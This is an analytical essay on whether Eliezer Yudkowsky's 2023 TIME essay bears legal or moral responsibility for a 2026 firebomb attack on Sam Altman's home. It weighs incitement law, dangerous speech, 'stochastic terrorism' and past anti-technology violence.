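Altman first suspected a different piece of writing. Hours after the attack, before people knew what the suspect had read, he mentioned an "incendiary article" about himself and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives." He meant a New Yorker investigation, based on more than a hundred interviews, in which many people who had dealt with him described him as manipulative. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the suggested link unsubstantiated.

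Someone who blames a writer for another person's violence may mean that the writer committed the crime of incitement, encouraged the violence without breaking the law, should have foreseen it, or failed to disown it. These accusations require different evidence.

### Incitement

The American test comes from the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, and the Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

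Later cases show how demanding this standard is. In 1973 the Court protected a demonstrator who shouted that the crowd would take the street "later," because he had not urged anyone to do anything right away. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), it protected Charles Evers, a civil rights leader who told supporters of a boycott in Mississippi that anyone who broke it would get a broken neck. Some violence followed, but the Court noted that it came weeks or months after his speeches.

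The airstrike sentence does not meet the test for incitement. Yudkowsky directed it to governments, and the action he described depended on a treaty that did not exist. Readers of TIME could not carry out an airstrike, and the firebomb attack came three years later. An airstrike might well be illegal under international law, which would make it "lawless" in one sense, but it would still be neither imminent nor likely.

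Other countries punish speech at an earlier stage. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, it is a crime to publish a statement that the public is likely to understand as encouraging terrorism, even indirectly, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone acted on the statement. The essay would probably be legal under this test too, because a reasonable reader would see that it asked governments to make and enforce a treaty.

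### Encouragement

A writer can encourage violence without committing a crime, for instance by praising an attacker or hinting that brave people would know what to do. Steven Balik, an investor and data engineer with a following among venture capitalists, accused Yudkowsky of this kind of encouragement when he debated Shapira in the week after the firebombing. He said Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff" and called him an "esoterrorist," apparently meaning someone who spreads terror through obscure ideas.

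Shapira answered that Yudkowsky had been describing how to enforce a treaty. He recalled that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had seized on the word "airstrikes" in 2023 as proof that the whole movement was violent. He also asked whether "esoterrorist" was itself rather incendiary. Balik replied that he would keep using the word if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes. He also thought Yudkowsky was mostly "full of hot air," which is hard to reconcile with calling him any sort of terrorist.

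Balik was more persuasive about the public mood. He said people were confused about what the AI companies were doing, why so much money was going into it, and whether the public would get anything from it. He wanted the companies to stop talking like mystics and explain the practical benefits. If he is right, much of the anger comes from how the industry presents itself and from people feeling left out, and Yudkowsky's essay accounts for only a small part of it.

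John Alioto made the milder charge that Yudkowsky used violent rhetoric but wasn't to blame for what others did. His objection to the rhetoric can be developed into a serious worry about scale, because Yudkowsky told a mass audience that stopping AI was worth some risk of nuclear war. A reader who accepts this may feel that a fire at one man's gate hardly matters in comparison, even though Yudkowsky never suggested setting one.

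Newspapers often print arguments for bombing Iran's nuclear plants, and hardly anyone reads them as encouragement to shoot an Iranian physicist. Readers normally understand that a case for state action isn't addressed to them. The essay would count as encouragement only if it invited individuals to act when governments don't, and it doesn't.

In his 2026 post, Yudkowsky turns the accusation on his opponents, complaining that some of them taunt believers for not being violent. Such a taunt is closer to encouragement than the essay is, because it is aimed at individuals, concerns private violence, and treats restraint as cowardice or fraud. The Dossier came close to this in an article published after the firebombing, when it asked what moral framework allows people who expect extinction to limit themselves to "strongly worded op-eds and conference circuit speeches." It meant the question as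 an accusation rather than advice, but a frightened reader could take it as a challenge.

Telling people that only violence would prove their sincerity looks worse in light of a line that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama. As quoted in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, he wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere." No evidence suggests that he had read any such taunts, and he was explaining why he should do what he asked of others, not why he believed AI threatened extinction. But such taunts are reckless if an attacker may be trying to prove his sincerity.

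### Language about developers

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears are also concerned about dangerous language. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, wrote that it would become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats and attacks.

This concern fits research findings on speech that precedes violence. Susan Benesch, the American lawyer who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, studies expression that makes an audience more willing to condone or commit violence against a group. Such speech often portrays the group as a threat to the audience's survival, which makes violence look like self-defense. People portray AI developers this way when they call them murderers or say they are trying to kill your children.

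A well-known American case involved George Tiller, a Kansas doctor who performed late abortions. The television host Bill O'Reilly repeatedly called him "Tiller the baby killer" on air. In 2009 an anti-abortion extremist shot and killed Tiller at his church. O'Reilly had for years singled Tiller out to a large audience as a murderer, though he had not asked anyone to kill him.

Yudkowsky's essay does much less of this. He criticized OpenAI and DeepMind for their plans, but he described many researchers as people who feared the outcome themselves and felt they couldn't stop it by resigning. In his account, the deadly threat is the machine, which would kill its builders along with everyone else. A reader could still conclude that the people building it are a threat, and no writer who thinks a company's product could end the world can entirely prevent that. But writers and campaigners can avoid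 describing those people as killers, and the movement's critics are right to insist that they do.

### Foreseeable influence and "stochastic terrorism"

The accusation that fits the essay best is that Yudkowsky should have known somebody would respond with violence. Critics often call such cases "stochastic terrorism," a term an anonymous blogger popularized in 2011 for the use of mass media to provoke attacks that are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable." In a large enough audience somebody will probably act, but nobody can say who.

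If *n* people read a message and each independently has a chance *x* of responding with violence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. With ten million readers and a one-in-ten-million chance for each, that is about 63 percent. A message can therefore be more likely than not to lead to an attack even if almost every reader stays peaceful.

The accusation is flawed because the same arithmetic applies to any alarming statement that reaches enough people, whatever its content. By that standard, climate scientists, reporters who expose corrupt officials, and doctors who warn about a dangerous drug would all be guilty. So would the New Yorker, if Altman's first suspicion were correct. The word "terrorism" also implies that the speaker wants the violence, which no one can infer from the arithmetic.

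The same accusation could be made against the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, a supporter of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described a possible accident, later known as the "gray goo" problem, in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything alive. Drexler said in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term. In 2011 a Mexican group called Individuals Tending Toward the Wild sent a parcel bomb to a university near Mexico City, injuring two professors, and cited the gray goo danger in its justification. The link between Drexler's warning and the bombers is much clearer than any known link between Yudkowsky's essay and Moreno-Gama, yet it would be strange to hold Drexler responsible for the bomb.

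Foreseeability does matter when considered together with whether the speaker added to the danger needlessly. We judge other risky acts this way. An ambulance driver who speeds to a hospital endangers pedestrians, but we accept this if the patient needs help and the driver uses the siren. Similarly, we can ask whether a writer had good reasons for a warning and whether a less dangerous wording would have conveyed it just as well.

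Whether Yudkowsky was justified in warning the public depends on whether he is right about AI. If he is, the warning might help save billions of lives, and silence would be the worse choice. If his near-certainty is unfounded, he frightened people for little benefit. The firebomb attack doesn't settle whether he is right. The Dossier wrote that the most important question was what ideas had convinced someone that throwing the firebomb was reasonable, but an idea can be true even if somebody draws a terrible conclusion from it.

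Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay never tells readers that individuals must not attack laboratories or the people in them. Such a warning would have been easy to add, and he was writing for a mass audience about a danger he considered worse than nuclear war. He may have thought it unnecessary, since people who propose treaties rarely warn their readers against violence. It probably wouldn't have stopped anyone in 2026 either. The omission was a minor lapse of care, and it doesn't make him responsible for the attack.

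### What drives attacks on technology

Blaming the essay also requires considering what would have happened without it. People were attacking technology and its makers long before anyone feared superintelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* recalls how 22-year-old George Mellor shot the English mill owner William Horsfall in April 1812, during the Luddite revolt against textile machinery. Horsfall had boasted that he would ride up to his saddle in Luddite blood. The article argues that a data center, with its guards, fences and duplicate equipment, is far harder to break than a loom, so people who hate AI will attack human beings instead.

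The best-known modern attacker, Ted Kaczynski, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. He believed that industrial technology was destroying human freedom. In *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2022), the political theorist Sean Fleming traced much of his thinking to the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Although scholars can show that Kaczynski read these writers and used their ideas, few people think the writers are partly responsible for his bombings.

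Mauro Lubrano, who studies terrorism at the University of Bath, describes several kinds of militant in *Stop the Machines* (2025). Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as an instrument of state and corporate control. Eco-extremists want to defend wild nature against civilization, and eco-fascists combine a similar hatred of modern industry with racism. They agree on little except that the technological system can't be reformed and must be destroyed. Yudkowsky differs from all of them on this point, since he wants existing governments to regulate one technology and doesn't object to most others.

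Data centers had been targets before the essay appeared. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who was planning to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. He hoped to knock out much of the internet and hurt the federal agencies he thought relied on it. He pleaded guilty and received ten years in prison.

In Indianapolis in the spring of 2026, someone shot at the home of a city councilor who had supported a local data center, and left a note opposing data centers without saying why. Local opponents of these projects usually complain about electricity bills, water use and noise, concerns that don't depend on any view about superintelligence.

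Some people who don't fear extinction from AI also support such attacks. Mowshowitz was most alarmed by the comments on an Instagram post, where members of the general public cheered the firebombing. He compared them to the reaction to the killing of the UnitedHealthcare chief executive. Threats and violence against public figures of both American parties had also risen, so he thought the trend needed an explanation unrelated to AI. Critics of the AI industry have been threatened too. Mowshowitz quoted one prominent critic, Gary Marcus, who said that an investor had called for violence against him.

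Fear of extinction may still have played a part in the San Francisco case. If the document is genuine, that fear gave Moreno-Gama his reason and his choice of victim. An unstable person may take a justification from whatever ideas are at hand, but those ideas still affect whom he attacks. A psychiatric diagnosis also does not rule out an ideological motive. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 terrorists who had acted alone or in pairs, and found that nearly a third had a history of mental illness. The jury may therefore have to accept parts of both lawyers' accounts.

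### Failure to disown

PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama after the news broke and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for." Stop AI, a separate group that organizes protests against AI companies, denied any involvement and said that it "seeks to protect human life." Mowshowitz condemned political violence without exceptions and wrote that it would be immoral even if it worked. Yudkowsky published a long argument against it, though he emphasized its futility more than some readers wanted.

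The Dossier accepted that the groups' statements were sincere but objected that they "don't close the logical trap" that believers in extinction have set for themselves. But the supposed trap depends on the assumption that violence would help, and the people the Dossier criticized had explained at length why it wouldn't. They could satisfy the objection only by no longer saying that AI may kill everyone. That would be giving up a belief about the world rather than disowning violence, and nobody should have to give up such a belief because a stranger threw a firebomb.

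A movement's conduct before an attack is better evidence of its stance on violence than a statement issued afterward. In November 2025, Stop AI announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police and warned the AI companies that he might be dangerous. This was a far greater sacrifice than issuing a press statement, since the group exposed one of its own leaders to protect the people it was protesting against.

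PauseAI's record with Moreno-Gama is harder to judge. If Shapira remembers correctly, members saw a worrying message and rejected it at once, but the group banned him only after the attack. A vague remark in a chat forum is weak grounds for calling the police, and most people who post one never hurt anybody. Still, Gill and his colleagues found that in 64 percent of their cases the attacker had told family or friends what he intended. Moderators of a forum full of frightened people should therefore do more than reply that the group doesn't believe in violence. They can ask the person privately what he meant, and report him if the answer is alarming.
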